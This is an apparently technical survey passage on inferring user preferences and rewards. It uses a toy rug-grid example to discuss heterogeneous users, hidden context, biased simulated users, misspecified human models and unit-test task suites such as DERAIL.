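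The learner's agent uses the same kind of planner, with the inferred preferences in place of the true ones. In each session, the user completes the task, the agent attempts it with the preferences inferred so far, and the learner compares the two results and revises its list. The experiments had ten users with five tasks each, repeated with five seeds. The learner does not use the reward, which serves only to score the agent's collection. A second score compares the inferred and true lists by dividing the number of preferences in both by the number in either. A learner with three of the four true preferences and one false one would score 3/5.

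Neutral objects make the user's behaviour ambiguous, because the user picks one up only if it lies on the way to something else. The learner receives only a text list of the objects and which ones the user took, without their locations. In one example from the paper, the user likes yellow and circles and dislikes red and squares. The user takes a yellow triangle, a blue circle and a green pentagon, and leaves a red pentagon and a red square. The green pentagon is neutral for this user. A learner that took every pickup as a sign of liking would need a third liked attribute to explain it, which no PICK UP user has. Even for a learner that knew the rules and allowed for neutral objects, 26 of the 144 possible users would still fit these choices.

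A map would help only partly. The learner could conclude that the user wanted an object if it lay well away from every shortest route, but could not tell if it lay on one. In that case, the planner's tie-breaking could decide whether the user took the object at all. Of the 70 shortest paths between opposite corners of an empty 5×5 grid, 36 pass through the centre cell. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues introduced the ambiguity on purpose, since describing a task in words often loses information. To allow for it, their method checks an inferred preference against at least three examples before discarding it, instead of the two it requires in their writing tasks.

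### Names and types

In PICK UP, the identifier marks which examples come from the same person. A learner can use it to fit a separate reward to each user, as *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) does with the Boltzmann rule for pairs, usually called the Bradley–Terry model in this literature. But the learner must then learn each user's reward from that user's data alone, and it starts with no information about a new user's reward.

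*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* instead writes each user's weights as a common part plus a personal deviation. If users A and B have weights of 0 and −5, the common part could be −2.5 and their deviations +2.5 and −2.5. The fitting procedure penalises large deviations. Setting all deviations to zero leaves a reward for the population as a whole, and comparing its predictions with those of the full model shows how much the deviations add.

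Sharing works only if the users differ enough. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies learners that must discover both the features and each user's weights. If the users' weight vectors together cover every direction of reward that could change the best choice, a simple greedy learner's total regret stays bounded however long it runs. Otherwise, the regret of every learner in a natural class keeps growing, at least logarithmically. A grid whose designer supplies the features avoids this difficulty, so success there is little evidence that a method can find the features itself.

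When the data doesn't identify users, the designer can assume a few latent types. *MiCRo* (2025), a method for language models, treats each recorded choice as coming from one of K latent types, each with its own reward, and lets the mix of types depend on the prompt. The researcher has to choose K. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also gives each type its own linear reward, but trains one model to infer a new person's reward from a few of that person's choices.

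### When the context changes

The same user can behave differently in different contexts. Suppose a third user doesn't mind crossing the rug in dry shoes but minds it a great deal in wet ones. A designer could treat this person as two users, one with w = 0 for dry shoes and one with w = −5 for wet shoes. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues did something similar in their writing tasks. They started from a benchmark in which one person wanted a different style for each topic, so a learner first had to recognise the topic. They turned each topic into a separate, named user so that they could study preference inference without context recognition.

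The same move in the grid means learning a new reward for every context. Nothing that the learner finds out about wet shoes helps it with damp ones. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, propose that the preference stays fixed while the context changes how much each feature matters. Their reward, in its linear form, is

R(s) = θ₁φ′₁(φ₁(s), s) + … + θₘφ′ₘ(φₘ(s), s)

Here φᵢ(s) is an ordinary feature of the state, such as distance from the stove, scaled to the range 0 to 1. The calibrated feature φ′ᵢ adjusts that value based on the whole state, including the context. The weights θ are the user's preferences and don't depend on the context.

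In the rug grid, φ would be 1 on the rug and 0 elsewhere, and φ′ could be φ multiplied by the wetness of the shoes, from 0 to 1. With θ = −5, stepping onto the rug carries no penalty in dry shoes and a penalty of 5 in soaked ones. The best route changes at a wetness of 0.4, where the penalty reaches 2. If the owner buys a more valuable rug and θ becomes −10, the best route changes at 0.2, and the learner doesn't need to relearn how wetness affects the penalty.

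Choices between routes reveal only the product of θ and φ′. A weight of −5 at a wetness of 0.4 gives the same behaviour as a weight of −2 at full wetness. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues therefore also show the user two states and ask in which one the robot better respects a single named feature, with "equally" as a possible answer. They use these answers to determine the calibrated features, then infer the weights from ordinary comparisons between states.

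The experiments used three simulated tasks in which a robot arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil. Each task had three features and two contextual elements, such as the heat of the stove and the fullness of the cup. The score was how often the learned reward and the simulated user's true reward favored the same state in a pair. The comparison method learned a shared representation from several training rewards at once. With 5 to 10 preference questions, the calibrated features did up to 15% better, and they needed about a tenth as many questions to reach the same accuracy. Those counts exclude the questions both methods used beforehand to learn the features, which numbered 100 when one feature depended on context and 300 when all three did. The new method also had an advantage in the one-feature experiments because the experimenters specified which feature was affected and used all 100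 questions on it. The gap narrowed when all three features depended on context.

The learned features also missed some cases where a feature should stop mattering, such as distance from a stove when the stove is off. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute this to random sampling of a continuous space, which can leave no questions about important regions. In a small grid, the designer could avoid this failure by asking about every cell in every context.

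In a 12-person study, participants rated the calibrated features as closer to their own wishes than the uncalibrated ones, even after only 25 questions. Ratings improved up to about 50 questions and then levelled off. The participants also disagreed about the effect of context. For the distance between a sharp utensil and a person, six shared one general pattern and the other six described five variations. A test whose simulated users differ only in θ would therefore omit some of the variety that a real system would meet.

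### A context only the user can see

In the examples so far, the learner could see how wet the shoes were. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) built three navigation tasks in which the expert sees a context but the learner sees only the agent's position. The agent moves in a continuous square rather than between cells, in steps of 0.1 with a little noise. It starts at the bottom and earns its first reward in the central region. In the simplest task, a hidden bit drawn once per episode determines whether the final reward is at the left or right edge.

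The two harder tasks add a second choice between left and right after the agent is teleported to the top of the square. In one task a single bit determines both choices, so there are only two kinds of trajectory, while in the other each choice has its own bit, so there are four. Benac and colleagues first fitted one reward to all 500 demonstrations in the usual way. They then froze it and, for each trajectory, looked for the smallest extra reward that would make the expert's actions look near-optimal.

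| Task | Accuracy at the choices, one reward | Accuracy with extra rewards | Size of extra rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice, one hidden bit | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Two choices, one hidden bit | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Two choices, two hidden bits | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |

Away from the choices, the single reward predicted more than 99% of actions in every task. The sizes in the last column follow the number of hidden bits rather than the number of choices. The accuracies in the third column are less impressive than they look because the method fits each extra reward to the same trajectory whose actions it then explains. Benac and colleagues intend the method to measure how much information a data set may lack. It doesn't predict which way the next expert will turn, and they don't claim that it does.

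The rug grid shows what goes wrong if a learner ignores the possibility of a hidden context. Suppose the user with wet and dry shoes never errs, and it rains every other day. The user takes the direct route half the time. A learner that sees only the route infers w = −2 and concludes that the user is indifferent, although the user has a firm preference every day. The learner can't tell from the routes alone whether the user is indifferent or has preferences that depend on something unobserved. Benac and colleagues make the same point about medical records. If doctors choose between two treatments based on a measurement that nobody recorded, the less common treatment looks like a mistake. Benac and colleagues prefer the hidden-context explanation because they trust the doctors, and someone who trusted the records more would prefer the explanation that the doctors made mistakes.

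### Users A and B in one data set

Combining choices from different people in one data set causes the same problem if the learner doesn't know who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the learner's input, such as the identity of the person answering.

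Suppose equal numbers of users A and B choose between the direct route and the detour. User A takes the detour with probability 0.119 and user B with probability 0.953, so the average is 0.536. If the learner assumes a single user, it solves

1 / (1 + exp(2 + w)) = 0.536

and finds w ≈ −2.14. Under that reward, the direct route returns 5.86 and the detour 6, so everyone gets the detour. User B loses nothing and user A loses 2. No user in the population has a weight near −2.14, and it isn't the average weight either, which is −2.5.

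If one route has to serve everybody, the detour is still the right one here, because it returns 6 to each user while the direct route returns 5.5 on average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single policy should naturally target the average reward over user types. Fitting one reward to pooled choices doesn't optimize that average, and it led to the right route here by luck. Suppose 60% of users are of type A and 40% are allergic to the rug, with w = −20. The detour's share of the choices is then 0.47, the learner infers w ≈ −1.89, and everyone crosses the rug. Each allergic user gets 18 less than the detour would have given them, and the average return is 0 instead of 6.

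The learner goes wrong because how often a user picks an option barely changes once the preference is strong. User B already picks the detour 95% of the time, and a user who minds the rug four times as much can pick it at most 100% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in general that, with enough data, a single reward fitted in this way ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats another one. Their example is a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users are well off and slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave out information that the other users badly need.

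Users can also exploit the rule. If every user A in the evenly split population always answered "direct", the detour's share would fall from 0.536 to 0.476 and the learner would send everyone across the rug. User A would gain 2 and user B would lose 3.

An uneven data set has a similar effect. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) split each user's reward into a personal part and a part that all users share, such as a large penalty for unsafe states. They prove that a single reward fitted to pooled choices learns to rank safe trajectories above unsafe ones. But once one user's share of the data passes a threshold, the reward also matches that user's ranking of everything else. The threshold is one half when there are two routes and users never err. In two simulated tasks where the majority contributed ten times as much data as the others, the learned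 reward favoured safe trajectories and, among those, the ones the majority preferred.

With more than two options, the Borda count also depends on how often the designer shows each option. Shirali and colleagues found that changing these frequencies could alter the ranking in 306 of 1,519 survey questions. They also built a small solvable environment with 40 prompts, 40 possible responses and three equally common user types who favoured different responses. The average reward was highest near the favourites of the two outer types, but the standard method, which trains a policy directly on the pooled choices, preferred responses between them.

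### Telling the users apart again

More anonymous answers to the same question don't help. The detour's share would also be 0.536 if a third of the users enjoyed the rug (w = 1) and the rest had w = −3.27. The average weight would then be −1.85, and the direct route would be better for the population. No learner can distinguish this population from an even mix of A and B by counting answers. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that the ranking of options by average reward can't be learned without information about who answered.

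A second layout can at least show that the pooled reward does not fit both users. With the centre cell walled off, the detour returns 4, and users A and B together take it with probability 0.37, while the pooled reward predicts 0.14. However, a learner that can also adjust β can fit both layouts with a single careless user with w = −2.44 and β = 0.33, and so mistake the users' disagreement for error. A third layout, where the detour returns 2, reveals this mistake because the careless user would take the detour with probability 0.24, while A and B together take it with probability 0.14.

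As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a distribution of values for each option instead of one number. Ideally, it would estimate 8 or 3 with equal probability for the direct route, and 6 with certainty for the detour. A wide spread is a sign that something is missing from the data, and a cautious planner can use it to avoid options that some users may hate. They applied the method to chatbot data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. It detected the conflict, and penalising options with a wide spread greatly reduced how often the model preferred replies that broke the safety rules. But the estimated spread depends on assumptions about the distribution's shape, and Shirali and colleagues prove that no estimator of the usual kind can reliably recover the variance between users from anonymous choices.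 Even a perfect estimate of the distribution wouldn't show which user wants which route.

Two answers from the same person contain more information than two answers from different people. If everyone took the detour with probability 0.536, a person asked twice would choose it both times with probability 0.29. In the mix of A and B, that probability is 0.46. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) relies on the same fact, though it warns that repeated answers from one user can be hard to get. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same user to estimate how much users disagree and to correct the pooled fit. The correction is only approximate, and in the rug grid it would put the variance of the difference between the two routes at about 3.1, when the true value is 6.25.

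An exact answer requires much more data. If one user of each type answers every question, the learner can keep only the questions on which they agree. Users A and B agree 16% of the time, so the learner discards 84% of the data. They choose the detour in 73% of their agreements. That share corresponds to a summed difference of 1 between the two routes, or 0.5 per user, which gives the correct average weight of −2.5. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any method that trains the policy directly and still reaches the right answer cannot avoid this waste. The alternative is to learn a reward for each type and average the rewards.

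If each user can have their own route, there is no need to average across users. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) trains an encoder that turns several choices by one person into a probability distribution over a hidden variable z, and a reward function that depends on both z and the state. The method requires data showing which choices came from the same person, but not names or personal details. Poddar and colleagues argue that distributional preference learning can express uncertainty about the reward but cannot predict it for a particular user. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also infers a hidden variable from a few comparisons, and trains a policy whose actions depend on it.

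The rug grid illustrates roughly how much this can gain. A learner that already knows the two types could ask each new user to choose once, then follow that choice. It would wrongly send 12% of A users on the detour, for a loss of 2 each, and 5% of B users across the rug, for a loss of 3 each. The average loss would be 0.19, compared with 1 for sending everyone on the detour.

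## Simulating the user's demonstrations and choices

Users A and B have mostly followed the Boltzmann choice rule so far. Designers also use several other rules to turn a simulated user's true reward into behaviour, and the choice of rule affects what a test can show.

### From a reward to a demonstration

The simplest simulated user follows the optimal policy, so user B takes the detour every time.

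To simulate a user who makes mistakes, a program can apply the Boltzmann rule to one action at a time. It scores each action by Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. At the start, user B's scores are 6 for going up, 3 for stepping right onto the rug, and 5 for each of the two moves into the wall, which only waste a step. With β = 1, the user goes up with probability 0.56, steps onto the rug with probability 0.03 and bumps into the wall with probability 0.41. The odds of going up rather than right are 20 to 1, the same as for whole routes, but this user often walks into walls. Raising β to 3 cuts the bumps to 9%, but the user then steps onto the rug only about once in 9,000 decisions at the start, so the learner's data would contain hardly any examples.

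### What mistakes reveal

Suppose a learner considers w = 0, −3 and −5 equally likely and then sees one detour. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, users with these weights choose the detour over the direct route with probabilities 0.12, 0.73 and 0.95. Dividing each by their sum gives the learner new probabilities of 0.07 for w = 0, 0.41 for −3 and 0.53 for −5. If the user never errs, the detour rules out w = 0 but leaves −3 and −5 at 0.50 each, however many more detours the learner sees.

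On average, a single choice from a user who never errs still gives the learner more information about which of the three weights is right (0.92 bits) than one from a Boltzmann user (0.42 bits). One bit is the information in a fair coin toss. But the perfect user's later choices only repeat the first, so the total stays at 0.92 bits. With more choices from the Boltzmann user, the total approaches 1.58 bits, which is enough to identify the weight.

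This works only if the learner assumes the right model of the user's errors. Suppose the user has w = −3 and never errs, while the learner assumes the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. After ten detours, the learner assigns a probability of 0.93 to the wrong weight, w = −5, because a Boltzmann user with w = −3 would almost certainly have crossed the rug at least once. More detours would raise that probability further. If the centre cell is then walled off, a learner that has settled on −5 takes the long way round, which gives this user a return of 4, while crossing the rug would give 5.

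*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives another case in which perfect choices reveal too little. A safe action returns 0, while a risky one either wins a prize or loses 10, with equal probability. A user who compares the outcomes without error prefers the prize to the safe action's return, and that return to the loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the risk is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. If the user sometimes errs, how often they err shows how large the prize is compared with the loss.

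### Users with built-in biases

Boltzmann users err at random, but people also err systematically, for instance by being impatient or overestimating their control over events. A designer can simulate such a bias by changing the planning calculation. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, derive a range of biased users by altering one part of value iteration at a time.

| Simulated user | Change to value iteration |
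|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Replaces the maximum with an average that favours better actions |
| Myopic | Stops after a few sweeps, or uses a lower γ |
| Overestimates own control | Makes likely outcomes of a move more likely still |
| Optimistic | Makes good outcomes more likely |
| Loss-averse | Compresses large rewards and gives losses a different weight from gains |
| Cares only about the peak | Replaces the sum of rewards with the largest one |
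| Hyperbolic discounter | Discounts the near future more steeply than the far future |

If user B plans only three moves ahead, value iteration stops after the third sweep. By then it has found the direct route, worth 3, but not the four-move detour, so user B crosses the rug. A learner that assumes optimal behaviour would infer that w is at least −2, whereas one that accounts for the short horizon would infer only that w is above −11, since the best alternative within that horizon is three moves of wandering, worth −3.

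Some biases have no effect in the rug grid, where nobody slips. A user who misjudges the chance of a slip behaves normally there, so simulating over- or underconfidence requires a grid with slips.

Impatience can also make a user inconsistent over time. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give the example of people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when day 30 comes. The researchers simulate two kinds of user with this bias in a grid. The naive user heads for a large reward but stops at a smaller one when it gets close to it on the way. The sophisticated user foresees the temptation and takes a longer, more dangerous path to avoid it.

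Chan and colleagues found that a user's biases can make their reward easier to infer. They used 20 random decision problems with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible rewards, small enough for exact Bayesian inference. The learner knew how the simulated user planned. With 30-step demonstrations, all of the eight biases except loss aversion had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than rational behaviour did. Many other settings made inference worse.

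A similar pattern appeared in a 5×5 grid of ice with a 20% chance of slipping, a penalty of 10 for falling into a hole and two reward cells worth between 0 and 4 each. Suppose one cell is worth 4 and the other is worth either 0 or 1. A rational user heads for the larger reward in both cases. A user who plans five moves ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1, and so reveals its value. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver with a planning horizon of 3 revealed about half of the information needed to identify the reward. A driver with a horizon of 7 revealed almost none, because all four rewards led to much the same driving.

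The benefit depends on the learner having the right model. A learner that assumed the Boltzmann rule for users with other biases could do worse than one that ignored the demonstrations and kept its initial probabilities. Learners often did much better than this when they knew the type of bias but not its strength, or when they mistook one form of myopia for the other.

### Judging fragments of a route

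Many methods learn from comparisons between short fragments of behaviour instead of whole routes. The usual simulated user adds up the rewards within each fragment (its partial return) and applies the Boltzmann rule to the two totals. Knox and colleagues objected in 2022 that this ignores where a fragment starts and ends.

Suppose user B compares a walk from the start up and then right to the centre with the same walk in reverse. Each takes two ordinary moves and has a partial return of −2, so the usual simulated user picks between them at random. But the forward walk follows the best route, while the reverse walk leads away from the exit. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a fragment by its regret. In a deterministic grid, this is the value of the first cell minus the sum of the partial return and the value of the last cell. The forward walk has a regret of 6 − (−2 + 8) = 0, and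 the reverse walk has a regret of 8 − (−2 + 6) = 4. A simulated user who applies the Boltzmann rule to regret prefers the forward walk with probability 0.98.

The two rules agree about the direct route and the detour, because both routes run from the same start to the exit. A test that compares only complete routes in a deterministic grid therefore can't show which rule a user follows. Regret was the better predictor of the choices Knox and colleagues collected from people.

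*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) then examined what happens when the simulated user chooses by regret but the learner assumes partial return. The learner ends up estimating each action's optimal advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much worse it is than the best available action. At the start, user B's advantages are 0 for going up, −1 for bumping into the wall and −3 for stepping onto the rug.

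Mistaking advantages for rewards does little harm when the estimates are exact. The best action in every cell has an advantage of 0 and the rest have negative advantages, so an agent that treats advantages as rewards still behaves optimally. It also learns faster, because each advantage already reflects the action's later consequences.

But these advantages are valid for only one layout. If the centre is walled off, moving right from the cell above the start hits the new wall. That action had an advantage of 0 in the old layout, so an agent that still uses this value would push against the wall forever instead of taking the long way round, which now appears to carry a penalty of 2.

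Errors in the estimates cause problems even in the original grid. If both fragments have the same length, adding a constant to every reward leaves the user's choices unchanged, so the learner can't determine that constant. Adding 2 to each of user B's rewards would make an ordinary move worth +1, so the agent would never leave. To fix this, Knox and colleagues included fragments that continue past the end of an episode, where every step earns 0. They tested this on 30 random delivery grids with 5 to 10 rows, 3 to 15 columns, one destination and varying numbers of coins, obstacles and failure cells. Agents that used the learned numbers as rewards did poorly without these fragments and far better with them.

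The remedy reduced the bias without removing it. In 90 much smaller grids, only one or two columns wide, Knox and colleagues compared agents that used the learned numbers as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest number. Performance differed in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, they could predict which agent would do better by checking whether the learned numbers added up to more than zero around some loop. When they did, the agent that used them as rewards never ended the episode, which was right in some grids and wrong in others. Knox and colleagues found this explanation by studying the same 90 grids, so the 73 out of 75 is not an independent test of it, although for deterministic tasks the reasoning holds without the experimental result.

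### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't determine both the reward and the model of the user. The damage a wrong model can do therefore can't be avoided just by learning the model from behaviour as well. They describe a user as a pair of a reward R and a planner p, which is any function that turns a reward into a policy. The learner sees only the resulting policy, p(R). A planner may ignore the reward and always return the same policy, so every reward is compatible with the policy the learner sees, and even perfect knowledge of the user's behaviour rules out no reward.

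At least four explanations fit user B's detour:

- User B dislikes the rug and plans perfectly.
- User B likes the rug, hates the exit and always picks the worst action available.
- User B wants nothing and walks this way out of habit.
- User B enjoys each of these particular moves for its own sake.

Earlier, watching user B in more layouts narrowed the range of w, but only because the learner assumed that B plans perfectly. More layouts don't help here, because each explanation can account for B's behavior in any number of them.

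Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the user's true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and planner together. A program that contains the policy needs only a few more instructions to add a reward of zero and a planner that always returns the policy, so this pair is about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes little more than two minus signs, so the explanation in which the user hates the exit is about as simple as the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones, because an accurate account of human biases needs so much detail. Their argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the true pair has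 the shortest description.

The result does not rule out learners that start with assumptions about the reward or the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that people must share some, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. In the rug example, the learner is given the exit's value of 10 at the start. This excludes the user who hates the exit and the user who wants nothing, but not a user who likes the exit, doesn't mind the rug and walks round it out of habit. The learner therefore needs an assumption about planning too.

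### How wrong the learner's model can be

Any such assumption will be somewhat wrong for real people. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors are harmless. Their learner has unlimited data, so it knows the user's exact policy, and it may infer any reward for which its model predicts that policy. They count an error as harmless if the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

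| Learner's model of the user | Same optimal policies if | Same ranking of all policies if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | The model is exactly right and the user shows every optimal action | Never guaranteed |
| Boltzmann | The user sometimes takes every action, and the best ones most often | The user follows the Boltzmann rule with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | The user fits the model with any weight on randomness |

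The Boltzmann model therefore tolerates user errors much better than the assumption of optimal behaviour, which allows for none. But it does not account for users like the myopic user B, whose most frequent action at the start is not the best one.

The argument that an error in β is harmless assumes that the learner can adjust the whole reward. A user with β = 0.5 behaves exactly like a user with β = 1 whose rewards are all half as large, and halving every reward changes no ranking. But the learner in the rug grid can adjust only w. If user B has β = 0.5, they take the detour 82% of the time, and a learner that assumes β = 1 infers w = −3.5. This learner still chooses the detour in the original grid, but it crosses the rug when the centre is walled off, for a regret of 1.

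None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even by the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate found the discount factor result surprising because researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily. These theorems require exact agreement, though, so they do not rule out that a small error in the model causes only a small error in behaviour. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) concluded that a very mild error in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

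Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) had been more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though under narrower conditions. They also begin with a negative result. For any task with continuous actions, they construct a user whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the learner's model in every state, but whose demonstrations still lead to a huge error in the inferred reward. This user departs from the model only in a tiny region around the demonstrated actions. Hong and colleagues consider such a user unlikely in practice, and the construction doesn't carry over to a grid with four moves because it needs continuous actions.

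Their positive result bounds the average squared error in the reward's parameters by a constant times the difference between the user's behaviour and the model of it. They measure this difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions, averaged over the states the user visits. The bound assumes that the data single out one reward and that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the parameters. Roughly, once raising a parameter starts to make an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again.

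The rug grid meets the second condition if w is limited to a range such as −5 to 0. If a user has w = 0 and β = 0.5, a learner that assumes β = 1 infers w = −1. The squared error is 1, below the theorem's bound of about 4.4. But Hong and colleagues also give a 3×3 deterministic grid that violates the condition. In its centre cell, going up is the best move when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

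Hong and colleagues tested the bound in three 8×4 grids with lava, a nearby waypoint worth 1 and a more distant goal worth 3. The agent moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The learner knew the layout and had to infer the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. It assumed a Boltzmann user with correct beliefs, while the simulated users either underestimated the chance of a slip or discounted the future too steeply. The researchers computed exactly how often each user would visit each state instead of sampling demonstrations, so the whole error came from the wrong user model. Small differences between the assumed and simulated behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward, and the errors grew less than proportionally as those differences increased. The same held in Lunar Lander, a continuous landing game.

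These grids were an easy test because only one number was unknown and each simulated user differed from the learner's model in a single parameter. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, so an error in the model can distort the inferred reward in many more ways.

### Crossing simulated users with learners

If the designer gives the simulated user and the learner the same choice rule, the test can show whether the method works as calculated and how much data it needs, but the test can't detect that the rule is wrong about real people. For example, a learner that assumes the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 will recover user B's weight from enough choices simulated with the same rule and β, even if no real person chooses that way.

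The remedy is to keep the learner and the true reward fixed while changing how the simulated user chooses. In the table below, user B always has w = −5 and makes many choices between the direct route and the detour. The learner assumes β = 1 and searches for w between −10 and 0.

| How user B chooses | Takes the detour | Inferred w | Regret in the rug grid | Regret with the centre walled off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
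| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 95% | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.5 | 82% | −3.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Never errs | 100% | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Plans three moves ahead | 0% | 0 | 3 | 1 |

A test with a shared model covers only the first row, where the learner is perfect. In the second row, the learner has a fault that appears only in a changed grid. In the third, it gets the weight badly wrong but still chooses the right route in both grids, and in the fourth it fails completely.

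Shah and colleagues ran a much larger version of this test in 2019. They used random 14×14 grids with walls, seven cells with positive or negative rewards, and moves that sometimes failed. Their six planners were optimal, myopic, overconfident, underconfident, naive and sophisticated. They also included a version of each with Boltzmann noise, for a total of twelve simulated users.

Two of the learners were designed to learn how the user planned. Both used a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure imitates value iteration. One first trained on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. The other, given none of the user's rewards, started with a network trained to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network to imitate only optimal or only Boltzmann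 users. They also modeled an optimal user with soft value iteration, a nearly exact planner.

The scores are the percentage of the attainable reward that an agent earned by planning with the inferred reward.

| Simulated user | Assumes optimal | Assumes Boltzmann | Learns planner, some rewards known | Learns planner, no rewards known | Soft value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
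| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Boltzmann | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive, with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Overconfident, with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

Soft value iteration scored highest for all six users without noise. If Shah and colleagues had simulated only those users, it would have looked like the best method by a wide margin, but it scored 8.7% for the plain Boltzmann user, whose choices are noisy. Noise had a smaller effect for the underconfident user, lowering the score only from 98.9% to 92.1%.

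Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the planner helps, but that the benefit is "dwarfed" by the accuracy lost in replacing an exact planner with a network. This is true for the optimal user, where the exact planner scored about ten points higher. But averaged over all twelve users, both learned planners beat the exact planner by more than fourteen points. A fairer comparison would also have included an exact planner that assumed Boltzmann noise. The lost accuracy is also partly due to the networks available at the time, and they expected better ones to make the approach more practical.

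The learner with no known rewards depended heavily on its starting point. When Shah and colleagues left out the initial training on an optimal agent, its score fell to 2.6%. Armstrong and Mindermann's result would lead one to expect this, since nothing now favoured a user who pursues rewards over one who avoids them. Yet this version predicted the user's behaviour best. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal user's actions, while soft value iteration, whose inferred reward had earned 98.1%, predicted only 25.7%. Ties between equally good moves lower all of these accuracies, but they can't explain the reversal. A designer who chose the learner that best predicted behaviour would therefore have picked one whose inferred reward was almost worthless.

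## Task suites that isolate one fault at a time

When a learner scores badly in a 14×14 grid with walls, failed moves and seven rewards, the score does not show why. The cause may be a wrong model of the user, an inaccurate planner or a programming error. Shah and colleagues could separate some of these causes because they tried many combinations of users and learners. Another approach is to build a separate small task for each possible cause.

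Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built *DERAIL*, a suite of tasks that each isolate one fault in methods that learn rewards or policies from people. They compare these tasks to unit tests in software, which run one part of a program on a simple input with a known answer. Unit tests are less realistic than end-to-end tests, which run the whole program roughly as a customer would. But unit tests are fast and reliable, and a failure points to the faulty part. This is especially useful in machine learning, where small details of a program can change the results a great deal.

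Freire and colleagues set three criteria for such a suite:

- **Isolation:** each task should test one thing, either a capability such as coping with noise or the absence of a known fault.
- **Parsimony:** each task should be as simple as possible, so that many methods can run on it and researchers can repeat the runs often.
- **Coverage:** the tasks together should test a broad range of capabilities.

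They hope that coverage gives some confidence about harder tasks, which is a separate empirical question.

Each program ran with 15 seeds and 500,000 steps per run, with most settings left at their defaults. Scores are returns normalised so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1. In the discrete tasks, the expert policy came from value iteration and scores were calculated exactly. Methods that learn from demonstrations received as many steps of expert behaviour as they took themselves, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain a low score. The method that learns from comparisons received them from a simulated user that compared trajectories by the true reward.

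### When luck looks like a choice

RiskyPath exposes learners that treat chance as if the user controlled it. A safe path leads from the start to the goal through an intermediate state. A shortcut leads straight to the goal half the time and into a trap the other half. Each step at the goal earns 1 and each step in the trap earns −100. If the first of an episode's five steps is counted at the start, the safe path returns 3, a lucky shortcut returns 4 and an unlucky one returns −400. The shortcut returns −198 on average, so an expert never takes it.

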